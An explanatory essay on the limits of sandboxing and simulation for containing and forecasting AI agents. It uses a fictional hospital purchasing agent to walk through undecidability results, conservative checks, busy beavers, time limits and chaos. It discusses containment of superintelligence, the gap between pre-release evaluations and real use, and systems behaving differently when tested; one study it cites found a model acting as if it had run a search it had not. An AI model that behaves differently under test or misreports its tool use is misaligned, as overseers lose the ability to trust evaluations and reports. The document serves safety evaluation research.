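# The limits of sandboxing and simulation as containment for capable AI systems

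## What a sandbox is asked to do: isolate a system and forecast its behaviour

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program runs with limited or no access to the outside world. Computer security has long used the word in this narrow sense. The definitions of "sandbox" in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology all concern permissions. An untrusted program may use only the files, networks and other resources it is authorised to use. One definition, from 2000, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web browser.

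AI developers also use sandboxes to predict what a new system will do after release, by watching what it does in a closed environment. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing and evaluating AI systems at bounded risk, with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. They add that the usual security mechanisms can establish a claim about isolation, but any other claim about the system needs its own evidence.

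The word "sandbox" therefore covers two jobs, isolation and forecasting. Isolation means blocking a system's effects on the outside, whatever it does inside. Forecasting means inferring from the system's behaviour in tests how it will behave after release. (Containment is the broader term for any arrangement meant to keep a system from causing harm outside set limits, whether by isolation, forecasting or both.) Isolation fails when the barrier has a hole, which an engineer can look for without knowing how the system will act. A forecast can fail even with a perfect barrier, because the system may behave differently outside than it did inside.

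Both jobs matter most for AI agents, because an agent can act on a bad answer, for example by spending money from a payment account, while a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it carries out multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Many current agents are built around a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies.

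An isolated agent does little if nothing responds to its actions, so testers supply a world model, a simulated environment that responds in place of the real one. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, describe world models as a way to observe agents in unusual situations without real consequences, provided the model represents the relevant parts of reality accurately enough for behaviour to carry over to the real world. Those parts may be few. Rosas and colleagues point out that a world model for testing a simple robot has to include only what affects the robot's actions, not the quantum dynamics of the whole planet.

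### A purchasing agent for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to hand its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent would read stock levels, compare offers, write to suppliers, place about 200 orders a day and pay the invoices. Before the agent gets any real accounts, testers build a replica of the hospital's systems, with a copy of the stock database, made-up emails from suppliers and a payment service that confirms transfers without moving money. If the tests go well, the agent starts 90 days of real work.

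The hospital is fictional, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends a similar procedure. Evaluators first build a mock world of synthetic websites, company documents and emails, and plant secrets and malicious instructions in it. They then run the agent in a sandbox that cuts it off from real files, networks and credentials and emulates the outside services. If the agent tries to delete records or transfer money there, it does no damage, and the evaluators can trace which intermediate step led to the attempt.

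While the agent works in the replica, the testers can protect the hospital's money without knowing anything about the agent. They need to know that the replica has no route to the bank. To predict the 90 days they would have to know a good deal more:

- the agent itself, meaning the model's parameters, its instructions, its memory, the tools it can call, the random draws by which it picks its words, and any update that the vendor installs in week six;
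- the state of the hospital on the first morning, including the mistakes in its stock records;
- how many patients will come, and with what illnesses;
- what the suppliers will do about prices, shortages and late deliveries, and what they will write to the agent, along with the forged invoice that a fraudster has yet to compose;
- how people will respond to the agent's own orders. A nurse who has once run out of gloves may start hoarding them, and a supplier who notices that the agent never haggles may raise its prices;
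- which outcomes count as harm. A day without a cancer drug surely does, a surplus pallet of gauze perhaps not;
- whether the agent acts in the real hospital as it acted in the replica.

### Why release rests on the forecast

The hospital bought the agent to use outside the replica. On the first of the 90 days, the agent receives the real payment account, and from then on the barrier around the replica no longer protects anything. Even if the hospital keeps the agent inside and uses only its output, the agent can still affect the real world. If a clerk copies its order list into the real purchasing system every evening, the orders still reach the suppliers through the clerk.

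Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make the same point about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They observe that isolating the machine completely may mean giving up its benefits. They then assume the best case, in which isolation works perfectly and human experts can test the machine inside it, and ask whether the experts could ever correctly decide to let it out. The same kind of question arises for a purchasing agent of ordinary abilities.

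Some isolation can stay in place after release. The hospital might have its bank reject any payment above €5,000, and the cap would hold whatever the agent did. But the agent could still make smaller payments, for example by placing forty small orders for the wrong catheter. To prevent mistakes like that, the hospital depends on the forecast of the agent's behaviour, or on somebody noticing in time.

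Companies and governments rely in part on evaluations when they make decisions about releasing a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* explains that deciding responsibly whether and how to deploy a system requires some ability to predict its behaviour in use. At present that ability is weak. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

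Forecasting may still be possible despite such results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a hospital that found it a poor guide could reasonably ask for a more faithful simulation, run many more times. But making the simulation more faithful conflicts with isolating the system, because the most faithful test environment is the real one, where the system is not isolated.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, met this dilemma at OpenAI when they tried to simulate the work of coding agents. Rebuilding the exact state of every outside service can be infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose, since the harms under study could happen during the test. They instead had another language model make up the tools' replies. To check the results, they gave a further model a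 real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code base, a store of earlier tool replies and read-only network services. That is good evidence that the replies looked real, but it does not show that they matched what the real services would have returned, which matters when, for example, a purchasing agent plans around a delivery date.

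### The forecast as a question with four inputs

Every forecast of this sort answers whether a behaviour *B* will occur if a system *S* runs in an environment *E* for a time *T*. In the example, *S* is the agent with its instructions and tools, *E* is everything that sends the agent an input, including the hospital, its suppliers and its bank, *T* is 90 days, and *B* might be "the agent pays for goods that nobody ordered". If chance plays a part, the random draws are inputs too, and unless they are fixed, the question becomes how likely *B* is rather than whether it occurs.

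Alfonseca and colleagues use a simpler version, a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns "true" if a program *R*, running on an input *D*, harms humans. *D* stands for the state of the world. The behaviour is always harm to humans, and the run has no time limit. It is useful to specify all four inputs because the answer can depend on any of them. The time limit matters, for example, when an agent orders slightly too little of a slow-moving antidote, because the agent passes a ten-day test but runs out of stock on day 70. To show that the environment matters, Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot controller that passes a large suite of simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter.

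In an experiment on smart homes, the simulator's accuracy depended on which behaviour it was used to forecast. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, replayed matched scenarios in simulation and on physical devices. An advanced simulator found no failures in 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second and could not be detected from the final state. The simulator may have been good enough for predicting whether a lamp ends up on, but it was wrong about whether the lamp ever flickers. A risk profile that the team had learned from measured trials, and locked before the evaluation, did predict failures on a path the team had never physically measured, and it beat a simpler baseline in all eleven held-out sessions.

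A total oracle is a hypothetical procedure that correctly answers every question of this form, for every system, environment, length of run and behaviour. With one, the hospital could get its answers before connecting the agent to anything, instead of gambling on the 90 days. Nobody claims to have a total oracle, but it is a useful standard of comparison because anyone who hopes that enough simulation will settle whether a system is safe is hoping to come close to one, at least for that system.

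Several limits apply to these forecasts. Undecidability limits the forecasting procedure, because no single algorithm can answer correctly for every program when runs have no time limit. With a time limit, running the program to the end gives the answer, but this may take longer than anyone can wait. In a chaotic environment, a tiny error in the starting state grows over a long run until the simulation no longer resembles what really happens. Language models are similarly sensitive, since one different word early on can change everything after it. Finite sampling means that testers who run the system instead of calculating its behaviour may never see a rare failure. Specifications of the environment and behaviour are incomplete, because nobody can write down every assumption about the system and its world or everything that counts as harm. Finally, forecasts assume that the inputs stay the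 same between the test and the release, which is no longer true if the system reacts to being tested or people react to the forecast.

### Three kinds of prediction

"Can the testers predict what the agent will do?" has at least three meanings, and the limits bear on them very differently.

The most demanding forecast predicts a single trajectory, the sequence of states or actions that one run passes through. For the hospital, it would list the agent's orders in sequence for each of the 90 days, with quantities and prices. It needs nearly everything in the testers' list above, and one late truck can make it wrong.

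A frequency prediction estimates how often something happens without predicting the sequence of events. At 200 orders a day, the agent places 18,000 orders in 90 days, so if it picks the wrong item once in 10,000 orders, the hospital should expect about two such mistakes. To estimate that rate, the testers need test orders that resemble the real ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Its score should be similar on other questions from the same set, but the tasks it gets in real use do not come from that set.

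Williams and colleagues addressed this by drawing their tests from real use. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then did the same for real traffic after release. Over 60 comparisons, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is a strong result for a forecast of this kind, but the method has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, the one model whose predictions the team had fixed before looking at the outcome, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, although it usually did better where a rate had changed by a factor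 of 1.5 or more. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team traces most of its large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove. A chat reply is also easier to forecast than 90 days of purchasing, in which each order changes the stock that the next order depends on.

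A proof of absence would show that a behaviour never occurs in any run, in any environment that the specification allows. A single run in which an agent pays a forged invoice proves that this can happen, but clean runs cannot rule it out unless they cover every case. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They tested the claim that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred at or above a rate of roughly 3 cases per 100,000. Their audit found none, but the claim only limits how frequent such behaviour is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

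Success or failure at one of these tasks does not settle the others. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel but can predict its yearly takings quite well, so showing that an agent's exact course is unpredictable does not rule out predicting how often it will do something. Proving that the agent will never do something may not require knowing its course either. If the bank's software rejects every transfer above €5,000, and the agent has no other way to pay, then no single payment will exceed €5,000 during the 90 days, whatever the agent does. This proof rests on the bank's software and would be the same for any other agent. Predicting whether the agent will order the right catheters requires evidence about the agent itself, and ten thousand clean runs in the replica support an estimate of how often it errs on orders like those tested.

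## Why no procedure can forecast every program

A total oracle would have to answer correctly for every program and every behaviour. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this even for one simple behaviour, halting. Some programs halt, while others run forever, such as a program that keeps adding 1 to a number and has no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to determine from a program's text and its input which of the two will happen. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

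Turing's argument begins by supposing that somebody has solved the problem. Let Halt(*P*, *I*) be a function that always finishes, and that returns "yes" if program *P* halts on input *I* and "no" if it does not. A programmer could then write a short program, here called Contrary, that takes the text of any program *P* as its input:

1. Compute Halt(*P*, *P*), which tells whether *P* would halt if it received its own text as input.
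2. If the result is "yes", loop forever.
3. If the result is "no", stop.

Halt cannot correctly predict whether Contrary stops when run on its own text. If Halt returns "yes", Contrary loops forever, and if Halt returns "no", Contrary stops. This argument doesn't depend on how Halt works, so any other algorithm for the task also fails on at least one program. The halting question is therefore undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time.

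Turing wrote his proof for what are now called Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It applies to ordinary software because of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can. The thesis has no proof, but nobody has found a counterexample, and an AI system that runs on a computer is a program like any other. (Some idealised physical systems can imitate a Turing machine too, and they inherit the same undecidable questions.)

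### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues extend Turing's result from halting to harm. They make several assumptions in the testers' favor, including that harm has a precise definition written in a programming language. Their function Harm(*R*, *D*) would have to give the correct answer for every program *R* and every input *D*. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it if Harm returns "false". Control cannot work without Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm cannot exist.

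For this they construct a program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which has two lines. The first line runs the Turing machine *T* on the input *I*. The second runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time to do so. The first line hurts nobody, because a Turing machine only writes symbols on its own tape. The computer reaches the second line only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) therefore harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*. The contradiction follows in four steps:

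1. Assume that Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes and is always right.
2. Apply it to the case in which *R* is HaltHarm and *D* is the pair (*T*, *I*).
3. Harm then returns "true" if *T* halts on *I*, and "false" if *T* runs forever.
4. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that nobody can, so Harm does not exist.

The proof holds regardless of how severe the harm is. If we replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to pay one forged invoice, the same four steps show that no algorithm can determine, for every purchasing program, whether that program will ever pay a forged invoice.

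The theorem covers the set of all programs, and a superintelligence would be only one of them. To apply the theorem to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that the state of the world can contain any input for such a machine, and that the program's language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is incomputable.

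This step is weaker than the proof before it, because an agent can run any program without letting its actions depend on the result. For example, an agent might run whatever code a supplier sends it, throw the result away, and then order one box of gloves. This agent can simulate any Turing machine, and its software may even include a command for emptying the hospital's account, as long as no path through the code leads there. A programmer who reads the agent's code can see that it will never empty the account, although nobody can tell in general whether the supplier's code will finish. The theorem does apply to a single agent if it runs any program a supplier sends and pays when the program ends. No algorithm can then predict, for every program the supplier might send, whether the agent will pay.

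### Which properties Rice's theorem covers

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about the function that a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it produces for each input. Fox (2024) states the result in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*: a property of such functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial, meaning that every computable function has it or none does. Alfonseca and colleagues list some simple-looking undecidable questions, such as whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, and whether two programs halt on the same inputs.

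Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on what a program computes. Fox calls these semantic, and calls a property syntactic if it can differ between programs that compute the same thing. Syntactic properties include those of a program's text, such as the number of instructions, which anyone can count. They also include properties of the way a program works, such as running time, since two programs can compute the same function although one takes a second and the other a year.

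Fox uses this distinction to dispute part of Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion. He agrees that containment is undecidable as they define it, because their definition covers only a machine's outputs. But he thinks a contained machine should also leak nothing while it works. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then produce a harmless output, and anyone watching the memory would have seen the secret. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Rice's theorem does not settle whether it is decidable. Fox makes a similar objection to their claim that nobody can decide whether a machine is intelligent. He argues that intelligence probably depends on speed, since few people would have been impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to reply.

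The objection is correct, but it helps testers little, because syntactic properties can also be undecidable. One example is the property "this program halts on an empty input, and its text has an even number of characters", which is syntactic because of its second half. Anyone who could decide it for all programs could solve the halting problem by adding a blank to each program of odd length. Fox expects containment to be undecidable under his own definition too.

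### One program at a time, and the price of caution

The hospital wants to know about one agent, and a question that is undecidable in general can be easy to answer for a particular program. For example, anyone reading a program without loops or jumps can see that it halts. Fox and Alfonseca et al. both stress that the theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but leave open whether someone can predict a particular one.

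The theorem also depends on what counts as success. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The proof needs the second condition because, without it, a trivial strategy that blocks every program would succeed.

Conservative checks are a middle ground between blocking every program and judging every program correctly. They never approve a harmful program but may reject harmless ones. The hospital's software team could approve a purchasing program only if it cannot alter its own code and sends every payment instruction through a routine that blocks amounts above €5,000. No approved program could then make a larger payment. But the check would also reject a harmless program that pays €40 for bandages without using the routine.

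Better checks approve more harmless programs, but any conservative check that always finishes must still reject infinitely many of them. If it rejected only finitely many, programmers could add those to a list of exceptions. The check would then approve every harmless program, making it the function Harm, which cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods exist, but with an arbitrarily small, positive error rate at best. They do not mention that a method can confine its errors to wrongly rejecting safe programs. They also note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They expect a superintelligence to fall outside any such class because it would be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the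 state of the world as its input. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about which programs will be useful. It does not follow from the theorem, since many simple, checkable programs are written in general-purpose languages.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, draws a stronger conclusion from the proof. She defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it obeys the safety requirements in all possible scenarios, and she gives the undecidability result as one of five reasons why this is impossible. But a safety requirement can sometimes be enforced without predicting what the AI will do, as with the bank's cap on payments. Haider's practical advice, to manage risk and keep monitoring instead of seeking perfect control, does not depend on her stronger conclusion.

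### Busy beavers: how far particular cases can be settled

The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, shows both how hard individual programs can be to forecast and how far conservative checks can get with them. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Knowing *S*(*n*) would solve the halting problem for every machine of that size on a blank tape, because a machine still running after *S*(*n*) steps will never stop. Therefore, no algorithm can compute *S*(*n*) for all *n*.

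In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver game to illustrate how hard containment would be. At the time, as they wrote, the busy beavers were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In the spring of 2024, a contributor to an online collaboration, known as mxdys, released a proof that *S*(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof, which determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Every step is checked by Coq, a program for verifying formal proofs. The mathematician Allen Brady, who had determined *S*(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of *S*(5).

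Since no algorithm can decide every machine, the collaboration wrote many partial ones, which they call deciders. A decider returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and the machines it leaves unknown go on to the next one. Most of the deciders use the same idea. To show that a machine never halts, they look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the machine's state together with its tape and its position on the tape) that meets three conditions:

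- it includes the starting configuration;
- one step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set;
- no configuration in the set is one in which the machine halts.

If such a set exists, the machine can never leave it and so can never halt. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, so the method doesn't need to forecast the run exactly. For the same reason, the method sometimes fails. If the set is too large, it includes a halting configuration that the machine would never reach, and the decider has to return "unknown". This is a conservative check that tests for halting instead of harm.

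The deciders handled all but 13 machines. The collaboration needed individual proofs for those 13, even though the complete instructions for each fit into a table with ten entries. One of them settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far too late for anybody to discover by running it. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

For six-state machines, Alfonseca and colleagues could cite a record of more than 10^36534 steps in 2016. The current record exceeds a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. About 1,214 six-state machines remained undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper. One of them, which they call Antihydra, amounts to a simple calculation that starts from 8. At each step, the current number n becomes 3n/2 if it is even and (3n − 1)/2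 if it is odd, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. The machine halts if at some point the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this ever happening at a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point, but nobody can prove that it will not happen. A frequency prediction can thus be nearly certain even when no proof is available. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can mislead, because a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does.

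Some larger machines are known to be harder still. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which has been an open question since 1742. If an agent were programmed to run this machine and to empty the hospital's account when it halts, nobody today could predict whether the agent would ever empty the account, even with its full program to study. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they do not, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove that from those axioms. The limit can therefore apply to an individual program, in the sense that a true forecast may have no proof from the axioms mathematicians normally use.

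### Building only machines that halt

One response is to build programs whose behaviour can be decided from the start, instead of examining arbitrary ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI system should provably halt. An ordinary neural network already halts when it produces a single output, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, so in principle a tester could try them all.

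Since 2^*L* is usually far too many, they suggest a filter. Let *J*(*i*, *o*) be a judge function that returns "true" if output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. The system computes its output and applies *J*. If *J* returns "false", the system replaces the output with a dummy answer that *J* is known to accept. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies *J*, whatever the network does. The guarantee requires the network to halt, because otherwise there is no output to judge.

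Agents break this guarantee because they run in loops. A language model writes its reply piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and developers cap the length in case the marker never comes. An agent program calls the model repeatedly, feeding it the results of its last action, and this outer loop may have no end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also describe a reward *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), in which *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and the penalty *C*(*t*) grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because it works whatever the agent is trying to do, whereas the penalty makes the agent stop only if it acts to maximise *U*, which would again have to be forecast.

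Once halting is decidable, the system's other properties are decidable for a limited set of inputs, but not if the inputs can be any length. Their claim that the other properties become decidable too is therefore too broad. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run some Turing machine *T* for *n* steps, and pay a forged invoice if *T* has halted by then. This program always halts, but whether it pays the invoice for some *n* depends on whether *T* ever halts, which is undecidable. The proposal therefore needs a limit on the input as well as on the running time.

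Even with both limits, somebody has to write *J*, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main difficulty in practice. *J* also judges one output at a time, so at the hospital it may accept each of forty small orders for the wrong catheter. The hospital may have no safe dummy answer either, because ordering nothing could leave it without a cancer drug.

### Finite machines and limited runs: decidable but expensive

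Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them. A machine with *M* bits of memory, counting the processor's own registers, can be in at most 2^*M* different states. If it receives nothing from outside and draws no random numbers, each state determines the next one. Once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. A tester who watches it for 2^*M* steps will therefore either see it halt or know that it never will.

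One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly 4 × 10^35. A kilobyte holds about half a page of text, and a large language model takes up many gigabytes. Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems that reach a final state within a manageable number of steps. They suggest something like 2^80, whereas a megabit of memory would allow 2^1,000,000.

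These figures are upper limits on the wait, and a tester can often find out much sooner whether a program will stop. For example, a program might count through every value a kilobyte can hold and then stop. Nobody could run it to the end, but anyone who reads its code can see that it will stop, and when.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because running a program on a given input for *t* steps shows whether it halts, or pays a forged invoice, within those steps. The hospital's question about 90 days has such a limit, so it is decidable too. The remaining question is whether a forecaster can get the answer faster than by running the program.

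No procedure can forecast every program in half the time it takes to run it. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's halting argument. Suppose a forecaster could always tell, in only *t*/2 steps, whether a program halts within *t* steps. A programmer could then write a program that runs the forecaster on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the forecast is that the program will halt within *t* steps, the program keeps running past the limit. If the forecast is that it won't, the program stops at once. The forecast is wrong in both cases, at least when *t* is large enough to allow for the few extra steps the program needs.

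The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. Let *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) be two ordinary time limits, such as *n*² and *n*³, for inputs of length *n*. If *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*), some yes-or-no problems can be solved within *g*(*n*) steps but not within *f*(*n*) steps. Not every long computation can therefore be replaced by a short one. Even a question that is short to write down can take a long time to answer. A limit of 10^18 steps takes only 19 digits to write, but checking what a program does within that limit may take all 10^18 steps.

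The theorem is about the number of computing steps, not elapsed time, so a faster computer can still finish before the system it forecasts. It is also a worst-case result. Any forecaster's shortcuts will fail on some programs, but not necessarily on the hospital's agent.

The hospital can easily simulate a single run, since taking the agent through 18,000 simulated orders requires about as much computing as letting it place 18,000 real ones. Covering everything that might happen would require far more. A 100-character message using only lower-case letters and spaces can take 27^100 forms, or about 10^143. The testers cannot try every email that a supplier might send on the first morning, let alone every sequence of emails over three months.

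### Irreducible in detail, predictable in outline

The programs in these proofs are contrived, so it might still be possible to predict ordinary systems without going through every step. Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that for many systems it is not, and called this computational irreducibility. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) places it alongside Rice's theorem as an impossibility result. Unlike Rice's theorem, which is proved for every non-trivial property, irreducibility has not been proved for most of the systems that seem to have it.

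Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change in steps, following a simple rule about their neighbours. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also studied these systems, and Yampolskiy quotes their more hopeful finding that a process can be irreducible in its details and still be predictable at a coarser level. They built simplified automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the originals without tracking the small-scale details, and a shortcut could predict some of the simplified versions.

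This reply is strong against the claim that irreducible systems cannot be predicted at all, but how much it helps a tester depends on the behaviour in question. A rough model may predict the hospital's monthly spending on gloves well, even though nobody can foresee the individual orders. However, coarse-graining removes details such as a single payment to a fraudster. Someone also has to find a coarse description that works for the system, and success with cellular automata does not guarantee that one exists for a purchasing agent.

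### Can a less capable predictor foresee a more capable agent?

Yampolskiy argues for a limit that comes from intelligence, not computing time. His proof starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict all its decisions. He cites chess and Go programs as evidence. Their developers did not know which moves the programs would make, and could predict only that they would try to win.

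He still allows for a good deal of prediction. Statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and the outcome of an intelligent system's actions may be easier to foresee than the actions themselves. A beginner playing a chess program, for example, can be fairly sure of losing even if they cannot guess its moves.

The proof works, at best, for people who have to predict unaided. A beginner with a second copy of the chess program can enter the same position with the same settings and read off the next move. The beginner can then play as well as the program, as the proof requires, but this is no contradiction because the skill is in the copy. The developers in Yampolskiy's examples could have predicted any move this way. A sandbox works on the same principle, since the testers run the purchasing agent to see what it orders instead of trying to guess.

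A less capable observer is still at a disadvantage in judging what the copy does. Suppose the agent in the replica suddenly orders six months' supply of one antibiotic. It may have found signs of a coming shortage that the testers missed, or it may have made a mistake, and the testers cannot tell which just by seeing the order in advance. If the agent is much better at purchasing than they are, they may have to wait for the consequences to find out, but in the replica their own simulation generates those consequences.

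The developers of a chess program that cannot send emails know it will not send one, however well it plays, even if they cannot predict any of its moves. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible therefore goes further than his argument supports.

The copy predicts the original only if it starts in the same state, uses the same random draws and receives the same inputs. The testers can arrange the first two conditions but not the third, because they have no copies of the patients, suppliers and delivery trucks that produce the inputs.

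## Why chaos limits how far ahead a simulation can predict

The testers can simulate the patients, suppliers and trucks from the hospital's records, but the simulation will start with small errors, such as a miscounted shelf or a truck that is ten minutes ahead of its simulated position. In many systems, a small error at the start causes only a small error later, but around 1960 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across a simulation in which a small error grew into a large one.

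Lorenz was running a simplified model of the atmosphere with 12 variables. To look at one stretch of simulated weather more closely, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later, it had simulated about two months of weather that looked nothing like the original. In his account, reprinted in *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), he suspected a weak vacuum tube, but then saw that the new numbers had matched the old ones at first and drifted away gradually, with the difference doubling about every four simulated days. The computer worked with six decimal places but printed only three. According to the American Physical Society, it had stored 0.506127 and Lorenz had typed 0.506.

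Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that small differences must grow in any system that stays within fixed bounds and never settles into repetition. A bounded system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier course and keep repeating itself. Lorenz concluded that no method can predict the sufficiently distant future of a bounded, non-repeating system unless the present state is known exactly.

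He also gave an argument that needs no equations. If two days' weather looked alike in every observation but different weather followed, no forecasting scheme based on those observations could have been right both times. The same is true of a hospital where two Mondays with identical records are followed by different weeks.

This behaviour got the name "chaos" in the 1970s. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule with no randomness, its motion stays bounded, and trajectories that start close together separate exponentially. The bound matters because, without it, a system whose trajectories separate exponentially can still be easy to forecast. For example, two savings accounts that start a cent apart and earn the same interest separate exponentially, but the difference stays the same tiny fraction of the balance.

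### How far ahead a given precision reaches

If two trajectories start a small distance *ε* apart, their distance after a time *t* is roughly *ε* × e^(*λt*). The number *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearly identical trajectories separate. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance *δ*. Setting *ε* × e^(*λT*) equal to *δ* and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

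*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/*ε*)

Lorenz's accident fits this formula. A doubling time of four days means *λ* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17 per day. With an initial error of 0.000127 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is about 38 days. Lorenz reported that all resemblance had disappeared "somewhere in the second month".

A simpler example is the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), which maps each number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. Substituting *x* = sin²*θ* gives 4 sin²*θ* (1 − sin²*θ*) = 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ* = sin²(2*θ*), so each step doubles the angle *θ* and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent *λ* is therefore ln 2. Lorenz used a similar doubling rule to approximate successive peaks in a model of convection, and found that an error *ε* grows to 2^*k* × *ε* after *k* steps.

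For a start at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, the formula predicts that the difference will reach 0.1 after about ten steps. In fact it first exceeds 0.1 at step 11, when the two values are 0.166 and 0.038. The horizon grows slowly as the initial error shrinks:

| Initial error | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | about 10 |
| 10^-8 | about 23 |
| 10^-16 | about 50 |
| 10^-32 | about 103 |

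Computers normally calculate with about 16 digits, which is enough to forecast 50 steps. Improving the precision from 10^-16 to 10^-32 only about doubles the horizon, because each extra decimal place adds 3.3 steps. A forecast of 1,000 steps therefore needs a starting value correct to about 302 places. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on better measurement.

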